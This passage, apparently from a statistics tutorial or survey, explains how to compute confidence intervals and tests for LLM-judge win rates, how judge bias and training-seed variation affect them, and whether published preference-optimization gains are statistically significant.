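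Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, whereas Indeed recommends bootstrap intervals. The results are compatible because Indeed tested at least 100 inputs, with an accuracy of 70%. With 100 inputs and five runs each, its bootstrap intervals covered the true value 94.8% of the time. Coverage depends on the distribution of the scores as well as their number.

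### Applying the results to prompt-level win rates

When prompts are independent, the coverage of a t interval, a log-odds interval or a whole-prompt bootstrap depends only on the number of prompts and the distribution of prompt-level win rates. The way verdicts within a prompt share answers affects coverage only through that distribution. Arawjo's results for scores between 0 and 1 are therefore the most relevant to studies with several answers per prompt. Some of the simulated distributions resemble likely win-rate data, because a 4 × 4 grid often gives a win rate of exactly 0 or 1 on prompts with a clear winner.

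The results for paired right-or-wrong scores apply directly to studies with one verdict per prompt, because a verdict scored 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss has the same three possible values as the difference between two right-or-wrong scores. To calculate a Bonett–Price interval, we add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, compute the usual normal interval for Cliff's delta (the share of wins minus the share of losses), and convert both ends to win rates. With 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties, the interval for the win rate is 46% to 64%.

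None of these simulations used grids of verdicts from two models, so the Wilson interval with an effective sample size has not been tested on such grids. Arawjo's software includes a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs but leaves its validation to future work. Zhou and colleagues simulated five runs on each of 99 problems. A normal interval calculated from the problem averages covered the true value 92.7% to 94.9% of the time, while a Wilson interval that treated all 495 runs as independent covered it only 60% to 72% of the time.

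A study in which A wins every verdict needs separate treatment, since S is then zero. For such cases Arawjo's log-odds method switches to the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact but cautious interval for independent successes. We can adapt it by counting each prompt as one trial. A prompt-level win rate can't exceed 1, so the chance that it equals 1 is at most the true win rate, θ. The chance of a clean sweep over N prompts is therefore at most θ^N. Setting this to 2.5% gives a lower limit of

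0.025^(1/N)

or 83.2% for 20 prompts and 96.4% for 100. This limit is valid however the verdicts within each prompt depend on one another. Treating the 320 verdicts from 20 prompts as independent would instead give 98.9%.

### Bayesian models

A Bayesian interval comes from updating a prior, a distribution of plausible true values, with the data. For independent wins and losses, Bowyer and colleagues use a prior in which every win rate is equally likely. After w wins and l losses, the updated distribution is Beta(w + 1, l + 1), and its middle 95% is the interval. This interval never has zero width, and the same distribution gives the probability that the true win rate is above 50%.

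For clustered questions, they assume that each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and a spread set by a second parameter, d. Their program draws many pairs of θ and d from the prior and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of successes in each cluster. It then computes the interval from the weighted values of θ. In their simulations, only this method had the right coverage at every sample size. Normal intervals with clustered standard errors were too narrow when there was little data.

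The comparison favours the Bayesian methods, because the simulations drew the true values from the same distributions that these methods used as priors. Under that condition, a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched distributions and found that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of normal intervals. Arawjo found that Bowyer and colleagues' method for comparing two models on the same right-or-wrong questions deteriorated with more than about 125 items. The Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and was much faster to compute.

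The clustered model also doesn't quite fit a grid of verdicts. It assumes that verdicts on a prompt are independent once we know that prompt's true win rate, but verdicts that share an answer are still correlated. The model would treat this extra correlation as differences between prompts and so overestimate τ². Its interval for the overall win rate might still be reasonable, since both sources of variation affect the spread of the prompt-level win rates, but this too needs testing. A fuller hierarchical model would include an effect for each answer, but would require more assumptions.

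### The case for a simple formula

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions. The central limit theorem gives the standard error, provided the scores have finite variance, which win rates always do. A published standard error also lets readers calculate intervals at other confidence levels or roughly compare the result with one from another paper.

The evidence supports Miller when there are many prompts. All four intervals for the 500-prompt study agree to a tenth of a percentage point. In Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs and five runs, the normal interval covered the true value in 94.7% of cases and the bootstrap interval in 95.2%, and their widths were almost identical. Indeed's engineers agree that the choice doesn't affect accuracy, but they prefer the bootstrap because it also works for statistics that have no convenient formula, such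 as a win rate adjusted for answer length by regression.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals work with thousands of questions, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse with large samples. They don't name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because it depends on the data. For win rates near 50%, a few hundred independent prompts should be enough. A benchmark with 500 prompts built from 20 templates doesn't meet this condition, because it has only 20 independent groups.

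### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| A few hundred prompts or more, win rate between about 10% and 90% | W ± 1.96 × S/√N |
| Fewer prompts or a more extreme win rate | Log-odds t interval |
| One verdict per prompt, no ties | Wilson interval with n = N |
| One verdict per prompt, with ties | Bonett–Price interval |
| Every verdict won or lost | Clopper–Pearson interval with N trials |
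| Pooled or length-adjusted win rate, at least 100 prompts | Whole-prompt bootstrap |
| p-value against 50% | Sign-flip test |

The 10% and 90% limits are rules of thumb. As in the earlier sections, the t interval uses the differences D_i to compare two methods that share a baseline. When prompts come in related groups, the bootstrap resamples whole groups, and the t interval uses group averages if the groups are of equal size. All these intervals take the judge's verdicts as given, so none corrects for a biased judge.

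The pseudocode covers the log-odds interval, the whole-prompt bootstrap and the sign-flip test for studies with several verdicts per prompt.

```
input: W[1..N], the prompt-level win rates, with ties as 1/2

mean = average(W)
se   = sd(W) / sqrt(N)              # sd divides by N - 1
c    = t_quantile(0.975, N - 1)

# Log-odds t interval
if se == 0:
    interval = clopper_pearson(wins = N * mean, trials = N)
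else:
    x    = log(mean / (1 - mean))
    step = c * se / (mean * (1 - mean))
    interval = [1 / (1 + exp(-(x - step))),
                1 / (1 + exp(-(x + step)))]

# Whole-prompt bootstrap
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw N prompts with replacement,
        keeping all answers and verdicts of each
    recalculate the statistic and store it
boot_interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored values

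# Sign-flip test against 50%
d = W - 0.5
count = 0
repeat 10,000 times:
    f = d with each sign reversed with probability 1/2
    if abs(average(f)) >= abs(average(d)): count = count + 1
p_value = (count + 1) / 10,001
```

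## Error that comes from the judge

A model judge may change its verdict when asked again about the same two answers. It may also consistently favour one method, for example because that method's answers are longer. Random changes largely cancel over many prompts, but a larger benchmark doesn't remove a consistent preference, because it affects every prompt.

### Why more prompts don't remove a leaning

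The standard error S/√N already includes random variation in the judge's verdicts, because this variation increases ζ_AB and therefore S, the spread of the prompt-level win rates. Asking the judge about each pair r times and averaging the verdicts divides this part of the variance by r.

A leaning needs a separate term. Suppose researchers choose J judges at random from all those they would accept, and every judge compares the answers to all N prompts. "Judge" here means a model together with its instructions, since changing either can change the leaning. Even with unlimited prompts, the judges would report somewhat different win rates. Let σ_J² be the variance of those win rates, and let S be the standard deviation of the prompt-level win rates after averaging over the J judges. Then

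Var(W) = σ_J²/J + S²/N

Adding prompts reduces only the second term. The table uses S = 0.275, as in the 500-prompt study, and an assumed σ_J of 2 percentage points. For simplicity, it uses the same S for four judges, although averaging would lower it slightly.

| Prompts | Judges | S/√N, points | Full standard error, points | Coverage of a 95% interval based on S/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.23 | 2.35 | 70% |
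| 2,000 | 1 | 0.61 | 2.09 | 44% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.31 | 2.02 | 23% |
| 500 | 4 | 1.23 | 1.59 | 87% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.61 | 1.17 | 70% |

The study with 8,000 prompts has the narrowest interval and the worst coverage. A study with one judge can't estimate σ_J, so you can't detect the problem from its data. Using more judges reduces the first term but can't remove a bias they all share.

### Running the same judge again

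Yorke measured how much a judge's verdicts change at random and how much they change with its instructions, using 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The answers stayed fixed, with GPT-4.1 mini as the candidate and o3-mini as the baseline. GPT-4.1 judged them under eight setups, one for each combination of three choices: whether it used Arena-Hard's criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, whether it reasoned before its verdict or returned only a label, and whether it received no description of the task or one that called it coding assistance. On one day in October 2026, Yorke ran the default setup three times and each of the others twice. The judge ran at temperature zero, which should make it choose its most probable words, but the output of models on a company's servers still varies from run to run.

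In three runs, the default setup scored the candidate at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is an even contest and strong preferences count for more than slight ones. The score moved by only about a point, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. Most of these changes cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline.

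| Setup | Change in score from default | Prompts with a different outcome from default | Prompts that change when the same setup runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% |
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% |

The label-only setup lowered the score by 4.09 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 5.7. This turned the candidate's lead into a near tie, at 49.4. Rerunning the label-only setup would not have revealed the difference, because its verdicts were much more repeatable than the default's. The missing reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop, because this setup also left out the instructions to write a reference answer and to look for mistakes. Yorke had almost no human or factual labels to check against, so the experiment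 doesn't show which score is closer to the truth.

Changing the judge model had effects of similar size. In single runs in May, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by 0.2 points, while replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by 4.0. The standard deviation of the three judges' scores is about 2.3 points, close to the 2 points in the example above, but an estimate from three judges is rough.

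Changes that cancel in the average still matter when researchers use the individual verdicts, for example as training data. On one programming prompt, the candidate's code failed all three supplied examples and the baseline's passed them all. The default setup still gave the candidate a decisive win in May, then reversed its verdict when Yorke repeated the run in August. A one-point change can also matter on a crowded leaderboard. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring, the three default runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models. Yorke deliberately chose two closely matched models, so verdicts would probably change less often for a pair with a clear winner.

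### Answer order and ties

Most of the changes under the label-only setup were new ties. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. A study that drops ties would therefore lose many more prompts under the label-only setup.

Some ties and narrow wins come from averaging the verdicts from the two answer orders. If Yorke's judge called a tie in one order and slightly preferred the candidate in the other, the result counted as a win. Counting these narrow results as ties reduced the share of prompts whose result changed on a rerun from 21.2% to 19.3%, so the original rule explains only a small part of the instability.

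A preference for the answer in a particular position can produce ties too. Take an example adapted from Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*. On one pair, a judge always picks A's answer when it comes first but only 20% of the time when it comes second, an average of 60%. The effect on the win rate depends on the design:

- If A's answer always comes first, A wins 100% of the time. This error has the same direction on every prompt, so it doesn't shrink as N grows.
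- If the order is random, A wins 60% of the time on average. The order then only adds noise, which shrinks as N grows.
- If the judge sees both orders and a split decision is a tie, A wins 20% of the time and ties 80%. With half credit for ties, the win rate is again 60%.

As with coupled generation, counting only outright wins would give a different result. The win rate would be 20% with this judge, but 36% with one who picked A's answer 60% of the time in either order. Even with both orders, a judge who always picked the first answer would produce a tie on every pair, and a win rate of 50% whatever the quality of the answers.

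Feng and colleagues also tested whether a more repeatable judge is more reliable. They varied the wording of the instructions, the order of the answers and the number of repeated calls to estimate the effect of each. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0 on 40 pairs of answers and 48 wordings. The chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but their measure of how much the verdicts depended on the wording rose nearly fivefold. Tests on 320 new pairs confirmed the increase.

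For example, suppose one wording makes the judge lean slightly towards A's answer and another slightly towards B's. At a high temperature, the judge gives mixed verdicts with both wordings. At temperature zero, it always picks A with the first and B with the second. Feng and colleagues warn that the usual measure of sensitivity to wording doesn't detect this change, because with few calls it also includes random disagreement. In their data, the measure was the same at both temperatures.

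Lowering the temperature also made the order matter more. When Qwen voted four times on a pair, twice in each order, the share of two–two ties rose from 19% to 39%. Across five datasets collected at temperature zero, the judge chose the answer shown first all four times in 905 of 929 such ties. With the same votes, the lower temperature appeared to reduce the judge's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points if a two–two tie counted as no decision, but to raise it by 8.0 points if a coin toss settled the tie.

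### Several judges on the same prompts

Messing studied the coverage of the ordinary interval when researchers rely on one judge. The study used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from anonymous models. Three model judges scored every match under five wordings of the instructions, and the average over all 15 combinations served as the true value. With 100 matches, intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage. With 2,000 matches, coverage fell to 78% because the intervals narrowed around the average for that one combination. Intervals that also allowed for differences between judges and between wordings kept coverage at 95% or more.

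These wider intervals allow for judges and wordings outside the panel, but the true value in this test was the average for a fixed panel of three judges and five wordings. Messing notes that the intervals are too cautious for a fixed panel, with coverage of 99% to 100% in another simulation. For a claim about the panel alone, researchers should keep the judges and wordings fixed and resample only the matches. In the formula above, that means leaving out σ_J²/J.

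A claim about judges in general needs that term, but three judges are too few to estimate it precisely. If judges' win rates are normally distributed, a 95% interval for σ_J based on three judges runs from about half to six times the estimate. Reporting each judge's win rate along with any combined interval would be sensible.

The choice of judges can matter far more than the wording of their instructions. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and the judges' disagreements about particular items for another 17%. Wording contributed less than 0.5%. Messing projected that three judges with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

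Messing also calculated how much a developer could gain by testing 27 variants of a model and reporting only the best score. At a projected 3,464 votes per model, the expected gain was 10 Elo points under human voting. With one model judge and one wording, it was 41 points, equivalent to a 56% win rate against an equal opponent. Averaging three judges and five wordings reduced it to 7 points. More human votes made the estimate more precise, but extra matches could not average out a single judge's bias.

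Radiologists have long used designs with several judges. *Nonparametric ROC Summary Statistics for Correlated Diagnostic Marker Data* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2012) describes studies in which several radiologists rate scans of the same patients from two imaging devices. A common analysis takes the difference between the devices' ROC areas for each radiologist and averages these differences, so a radiologist who is unusually accurate with both devices favors neither. Tang and colleagues replace the simple average with a weighted one, chosen to make a real difference between the devices easier to detect.

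For win rates, judges take the place of radiologists and prompts that of patients. If two methods face the same baseline, taking the difference between their win rates for each judge removes much of that judge's bias for or against the baseline, but not a preference for one method's style.

A claim about radiologists in general has to account for random variation in both the readers and the patients. For a similar claim about model judges, researchers can estimate the total variance by dividing the variance of the J judges' win rates by J and adding S²/N. This estimate is slightly too large on average, because the judges' win rates differ partly due to random changes in their verdicts, which S already includes.

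### Why high agreement with people is not enough

Researchers need human verdicts to detect a bias that all their model judges share. They often collect a small set of these, report how often the judge agrees with them, and then analyse the judge's verdicts as if people had given them.

Suppose people prefer A's answer on exactly half of all prompts, with no ties. Judge X makes few errors, all in favour of A, while judge Y makes twice as many, split equally between the two methods. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

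| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 95% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A's win rate | 55% | 50% |
| Chance of a significant result with 2,000 prompts | 99% | 5% |

Judge X agrees with people more often, but using it almost guarantees a false finding because its errors don't cancel out. The agreement rate reflects only how many errors a judge makes, so it doesn't show whether errors favoring one system offset those favoring the other, which determines the error in the win rate.

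In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges scoring from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often describe as "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. A judge with little random error gives a small standard error, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. For right-or-wrong scores, higher kappa reduced the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 about 37% of tests still gave a false positive.

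Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six model judges scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The analysis used the average of the judges' scores. A check against human scores for 30 essays per topic gave a kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial agreement". A Kruskal–Wallis test, which extends the Mann–Whitney test to several groups, found a clear difference between topics in the judges' scores (p = 0.00019). Trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another.

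### Correcting the judge with a few human verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human verdicts to correct the estimate. The judge compares the answers to every prompt, and people compare those to a random subset. The corrected win rate is

H_lab + λ × (J_rest − J_lab)

Here H_lab is the win rate from human verdicts on the labelled prompts, and J_lab and J_rest are the win rates from the judge's verdicts on the labelled and remaining prompts, respectively. The weight λ, usually between 0 and 1, controls how much the judge's verdicts count.

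Because the labelled prompts are a random sample, J_rest and J_lab have the same expected value, however biased the judge is. For any fixed λ, the second term therefore averages zero and adds no bias, but it can reduce the variance. If the labelled prompts happen to suit A unusually well, H_lab and J_lab will both tend to be too high, so J_rest − J_lab will tend to be negative and pull the estimate down.

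Suppose there are 2,000 prompts with one pair of answers each, and people judge 200 of the pairs. They prefer A's answer on 51% of these. The judge prefers it on 56% of the same pairs and on 54% of the other 1,800. If the correlation ρ between human and judge verdicts is 0.63, the best weight is about 0.57, and the corrected win rate is

51% + 0.57 × (54% − 56%) = 49.9%

| Data | Win rate | 95% interval |
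|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 2,000 prompts | 54.2% | 52.0% to 56.4% |
| People only, 200 prompts | 51.0% | 44.1% to 57.9% |
| Corrected | 49.9% | 44.3% to 55.4% |

The interval computed from the judge's verdicts alone excludes 50% only because it doesn't account for the judge's bias. The corrected interval is much wider than that, but narrower than the interval computed from human verdicts alone.

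With the best λ, the correction gives the same precision as a larger number of human verdicts:

effective human verdicts = n_lab / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n_lab/N)]

where n_lab is the number of labelled prompts. In the example, ρ² is 0.4 and 200 human verdicts are worth about 313. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, they would be worth only 333, since the gain can't exceed a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). The choice of λ matters as well. With ρ² = 0.12 and λ = 1, the standard error would be 4.2 points, compared with 3.5 from people alone.

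### The corrected Mann–Whitney estimate

When people and judges score answers one at a time, Arawjo applies the same correction to the probability of superiority. Each of the three win rates in the formula becomes a probability of superiority, calculated from every pair of answers in the two groups. Arawjo subtracts one half from the result so that zero means no difference.

To calculate the variance, Arawjo first gives each answer a number. For an unlabelled answer, it is λ times the share of the other group that the answer beats on the judge's scores. For a labelled answer, it is the share it beats on human scores minus λ times the share it beats on the judge's scores. Arawjo then calculates the variance of these numbers separately for A's labelled answers, A's unlabelled answers, B's labelled answers and B's unlabelled answers, divides each variance by the number of answers in that set,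 and adds the four results. When λ is 0, this gives the DeLong estimate for the labelled answers alone.

| Mann–Whitney test | Corrected | Judge's scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, simulated judges | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| False positives, real judges | 5.2% | 63.7% |

The test with real judges was deliberately harsh, because a different judge scored each of the two groups. The correction also made real differences easier to detect. For a Cohen's d of 0.3, the corrected test detected the difference 38% of the time, compared with 17% for a test that used only the human scores.

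Like the ordinary Mann–Whitney test, this test works for many answers to a single prompt but not for a study in which both models answer the same set of prompts. Arawjo leaves win rates to future work. But the same-prompt win rate is an average over prompts, so the simpler correction for averages applies, with prompt-level win rates in place of single verdicts.

### How many human verdicts a judge can save

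Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, apply a similar correction directly to pairwise comparisons. They use control variates, an older method for reducing noise in simulations. Let z be the human verdict on a pair, ẑ the judge's verdict on it, and μ the judge's average verdict over all pairs. They replace z with

z − α(ẑ − μ)

If the judge rates A's answer higher than usual on the labelled pairs, the correction lowers the estimate. Its variance is Var(z) − 2α Cov(z, ẑ) + α² Var(ẑ), which is smallest when α = Cov(z, ẑ)/Var(ẑ). The variance is then (1 − ρ²)Var(z), so researchers need only 1 − ρ² times as many human verdicts for the same precision. This assumes they know μ exactly, which requires far more judge verdicts than human ones.

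The table gives the average saving on Chatbot Arena and MT Bench, two collections of human votes on models' answers. ArmoRM and Skywork are small models that score answers.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, further trained on human votes | 24.8% | 12.6% |

For the last row, Zhou, Song and Zanette trained Skywork on votes about models other than the one under test. When they repeatedly resampled the votes, the actual savings closely matched ρ². Researchers can therefore estimate the saving from a small pilot before paying for the rest of the human verdicts.

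A saving of 12.2% means that 100 human verdicts combined with the judge's give the same precision as 114 human verdicts alone. Arawjo recommends a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, where the gain is about 1.5 times, and considers judges below 0.2 not worth using. GPT-4 does not meet the recommended threshold on either dataset. Zhou, Song and Zanette are more favourable because verdicts from a model cost almost nothing. Even the smaller saving could be worthwhile in a study like GDPval, where expert comparisons are slow. Judges have improved since GPT-4, but people often disagree about which answer is better, which limits how well any judge can predict one person's vote.

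The correction depends on choosing the labelled prompts at random. If people label only the pairs that look difficult, the judge's errors there may differ from its errors elsewhere. In Arawjo's simulations of such selective labelling, the corrected Mann–Whitney test had a false-positive rate of up to 25.5%. Researchers also shouldn't use the labelled prompts to adjust the judge's instructions, because the judge would then seem more accurate than it is on the rest.

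When the labelled set is very small, the estimate of λ becomes unreliable, and the result can be worse than using the human verdicts alone. Arawjo's software pulls an uncertain λ towards a more stable value and widens the interval. It requires at least 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends 30. The method also treats the human verdicts as correct, so any bias the human judges share remains in the corrected win rate.

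## What win rates can support in claims about alignment methods

Papers on alignment methods usually report win rates to show that one training method is better than another. To support that claim, the win rate must show that one trained model beats the other, and both models must be typical of what their training methods produce.

### The smallest leads that common benchmarks can detect

With one pair of answers for each of N prompts, no ties and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/N). An observed lead over 50% is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true lead must be about 2.8 standard errors.

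| Benchmark | Prompts | Standard error, points | Smallest significant lead, points | True lead needed for an 80% chance, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.76 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | 1.83 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | 2.24 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

If A's true win rate on AlpacaEval is 52%, only about 21% of studies will find a significant lead. Those studies will report a win rate of at least 53.5%, so they will overstate the lead by 70% or more. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the literature will therefore exaggerate small improvements.

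As in the 500-prompt study, four answers per model could reduce the 6.3 points for Arena-Hard v0.1 to about 3.4. The standard errors in the table include random variation in the judge's verdicts, which *SGDPO* (2025) found to be notably large on AlpacaEval 2. They do not include a judge's consistent bias towards one method.

Many papers compare two methods by their win rates against a shared baseline. On AlpacaEval, the standard error of the difference between the two win rates is about 2.5 points if they are uncorrelated and 1.8 points if their correlation is 0.5. The comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7.0 points in the first case and 4.9 points in the second.

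### Margins in published comparisons

Most of this literature compares new methods with two older ones, direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) and SimPO (2024). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. SimPO drops DPO's comparison with the starting model and averages each answer's log-probability over its length. Papers on newer variants often use AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model.

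In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) adjust DPO's main coefficient during training so that the preference pairs keep influencing the model. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B separately with this method and each of ten earlier ones. LSC-DPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score on both models, but the paper gives no error bars for that benchmark.

In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) change DPO so that training raises the probability of good answers as strongly as it lowers that of bad ones. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with 16 combinations of settings for each method and reported the best one. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its method, UIDPO, with DPO scores taken from the SimPO paper.

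The published percentages are enough for an approximate check, because verdicts between 0 and 1 with average p can't have a variance above p(1 − p). The binomial formula therefore gives the largest possible standard error when each prompt gets one verdict. The table uses raw win rates, without length control.

| Comparison on AlpacaEval 2 | Win rates | Gap, points | Gap in standard errors, correlation 0 | Gap in standard errors, correlation 0.5 |
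|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSC-DPO and DPO, Llama | 21.1%, 17.7% | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| LSC-DPO and SimPO, its closest rival on Llama | 21.1%, 19.2% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| LSC-DPO and CPO, its closest rival on Qwen | 16.1%, 14.5% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| AdaDPO and DPO | 46.1%, 44.5% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| UIDPO and DPO | 44.8%, 47.5% | −2.7 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

LSC-DPO's lead over DPO on Llama is significant if the two win rates correlate above about 0.22, which is plausible when two models answer the same prompts and face the same baseline answers. Its lead over SimPO is significant only if the correlation is above about 0.77. The data therefore reasonably support the claim that the LSC-DPO model beats the DPO model, but give little support to the claim that it ranks first among all the methods. The length-controlled gaps over the closest competing methods are larger, at 3.0 and 2.7 points, but their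 standard errors depend on a regression that readers can't repeat from the published percentages.

AdaDPO's gain over DPO is less than one standard error in both columns. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher, winning 42.9% (interval 41.1% to 44.6%), while AdaDPO won 41.5% (39.7% to 43.1%). Chen and colleagues rightly treat that difference as inconclusive. The intervals also look too narrow. With 500 prompts, the binomial margin of error would be about 4.3 points, but the published one is about 1.7, which would be right for roughly 3,000 independent verdicts. Each Arena-Hard pair is judged in both orders and, as Yorke notes, a strong preference counts as three wins. The 500 pairs can therefore yield up to 3,000 counted wins, and the published intervals were probably computed as if those counts were independent.

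Some published gains are large relative to their standard errors. *ConfPO* (2025) restricted preference training to selected tokens and raised four AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO by 3.6 to 5.2 points. By the same approximate calculation, these gains are 1.7 to 2.6 standard errors with no correlation and 2.3 to 3.6 with a correlation of 0.5.

A weak baseline can leave few prompts on which two models' results differ. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), a DPO model beat text-davinci-003, a much older model, on 770 of 805 prompts, and a SimPO model beat it on 769. The DPO and SimPO models' results can differ on at most 71 prompts, under 9% of the benchmark, so their near-identical scores provide very little evidence about which is better.

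Copying a competing method's score from another paper is also a problem because papers can report very different scores for the same method. For Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with DPO, *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports a raw win rate of 39.5%, Chen and colleagues report 44.5%, and the SimPO paper reports 47.5%. This 8-point range is wider than any gap in the table above, and differences in preference data and tuning probably explain much of it.

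### A better model or a better training method

Training also involves chance. The random seed, a number that starts the random number generator, can determine the order of the training data and the initial values of newly added weights. Two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different models, so a study that trains only one model per method can't measure this variation.

Suppose researchers train R pairs of models, one with each method, and compare every pair on the same N prompts. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of the true win rate from one pair to another. If S is the standard deviation of the prompt-level win rates after averaging over the pairs, then

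Var(W) = σ_T²/R + S²/N

As with judges, more prompts reduce only the second term. The table uses AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and, for simplicity, keeps S/√N at 1.76 points in every column.

| σ_T, points | Standard error with 1 run per method | With 3 runs | With 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.03 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 3.48 | 2.47 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 3.38 | 2.85 |

If σ_T is half a point, retraining adds little uncertainty. If it is 3 points, an interval based on one run and S/√N will be about half as wide as it should be.

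*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing which pairs of answers to label during DPO training at random with choosing them by an "active" rule that favours prompts on which the model is uncertain. The study used three training seeds for each combination of model, judge and selection rule. In tests of harmlessness with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the standard deviation of the win rate across seeds was between 1.0 and 5.2 points. With a weak reward model as the judge, it reached 38.7 points because some runs collapsed. These figures also include some evaluation error.

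In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), by contrast, the new method beat DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points, and the standard deviation across three seeds was only 0.3 to 0.5 points, so training variation is unlikely to explain the gains. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports both small and large differences between runs. Two SimPO runs that differed only in their seed each answered 57.2% of questions correctly. Two runs of KTO, which trains on single answers labelled good or bad, scored 47.8% and 50.3%, and they differed by 6.5 points on one group of 200 questions.

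*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested whether repeating the same training gives the same score. With the data, settings and benchmark fixed, variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report.

*Why2Speak* (2026) shows why a significant result for each model is not enough to support a claim about the training method. It trained three models with a reward for accuracy and three with a reward for faithful reasoning, then measured what it calls the dependence gap. The accuracy runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Every run differed significantly from its own controls, yet the accuracy runs differed in sign. Comparing only the second run from each group would have shown a much higher gap for the faithfulness reward, while comparing only the third would have shown a higher gap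 for the accuracy reward.

A single seed is sometimes defensible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts one seed for measuring training speed if researchers repeat the timing, but not for showing a 2-point gain in accuracy or that a method is stable.

### The probability of improvement over training runs

When each method has several training runs, the probability of superiority can also be used to compare the runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends reporting the "probability of improvement", which is the chance that a new run of method A scores higher than a new run of method B. To estimate it on one benchmark, researchers compare every A run with every B run and calculate the share of pairs that A wins, counting ties as half. The calculation is the same as for W_i,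 with trained models in place of answers and benchmark scores in place of the judge's scores.

The probability of improvement and the win rate can differ greatly. Suppose models trained with A average a 52% win rate against a fixed baseline, and models trained with B average 50%. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points for both methods, a new A model has a 99.8% chance of having a higher true win rate than a new B model, under the normal formula. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the probability is 68%. The average gain is 2 points in both cases, but a developer who can train only one model has a much higher risk in the second case that choosing A gives a worse model than B would have.

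*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) suggests a probability of superiority of 0.75 as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. An 80% chance of detecting a probability that high requires about 21 runs per method. With three runs per method, a two-sided Mann–Whitney test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level, because the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, even if every A run beats every B run.

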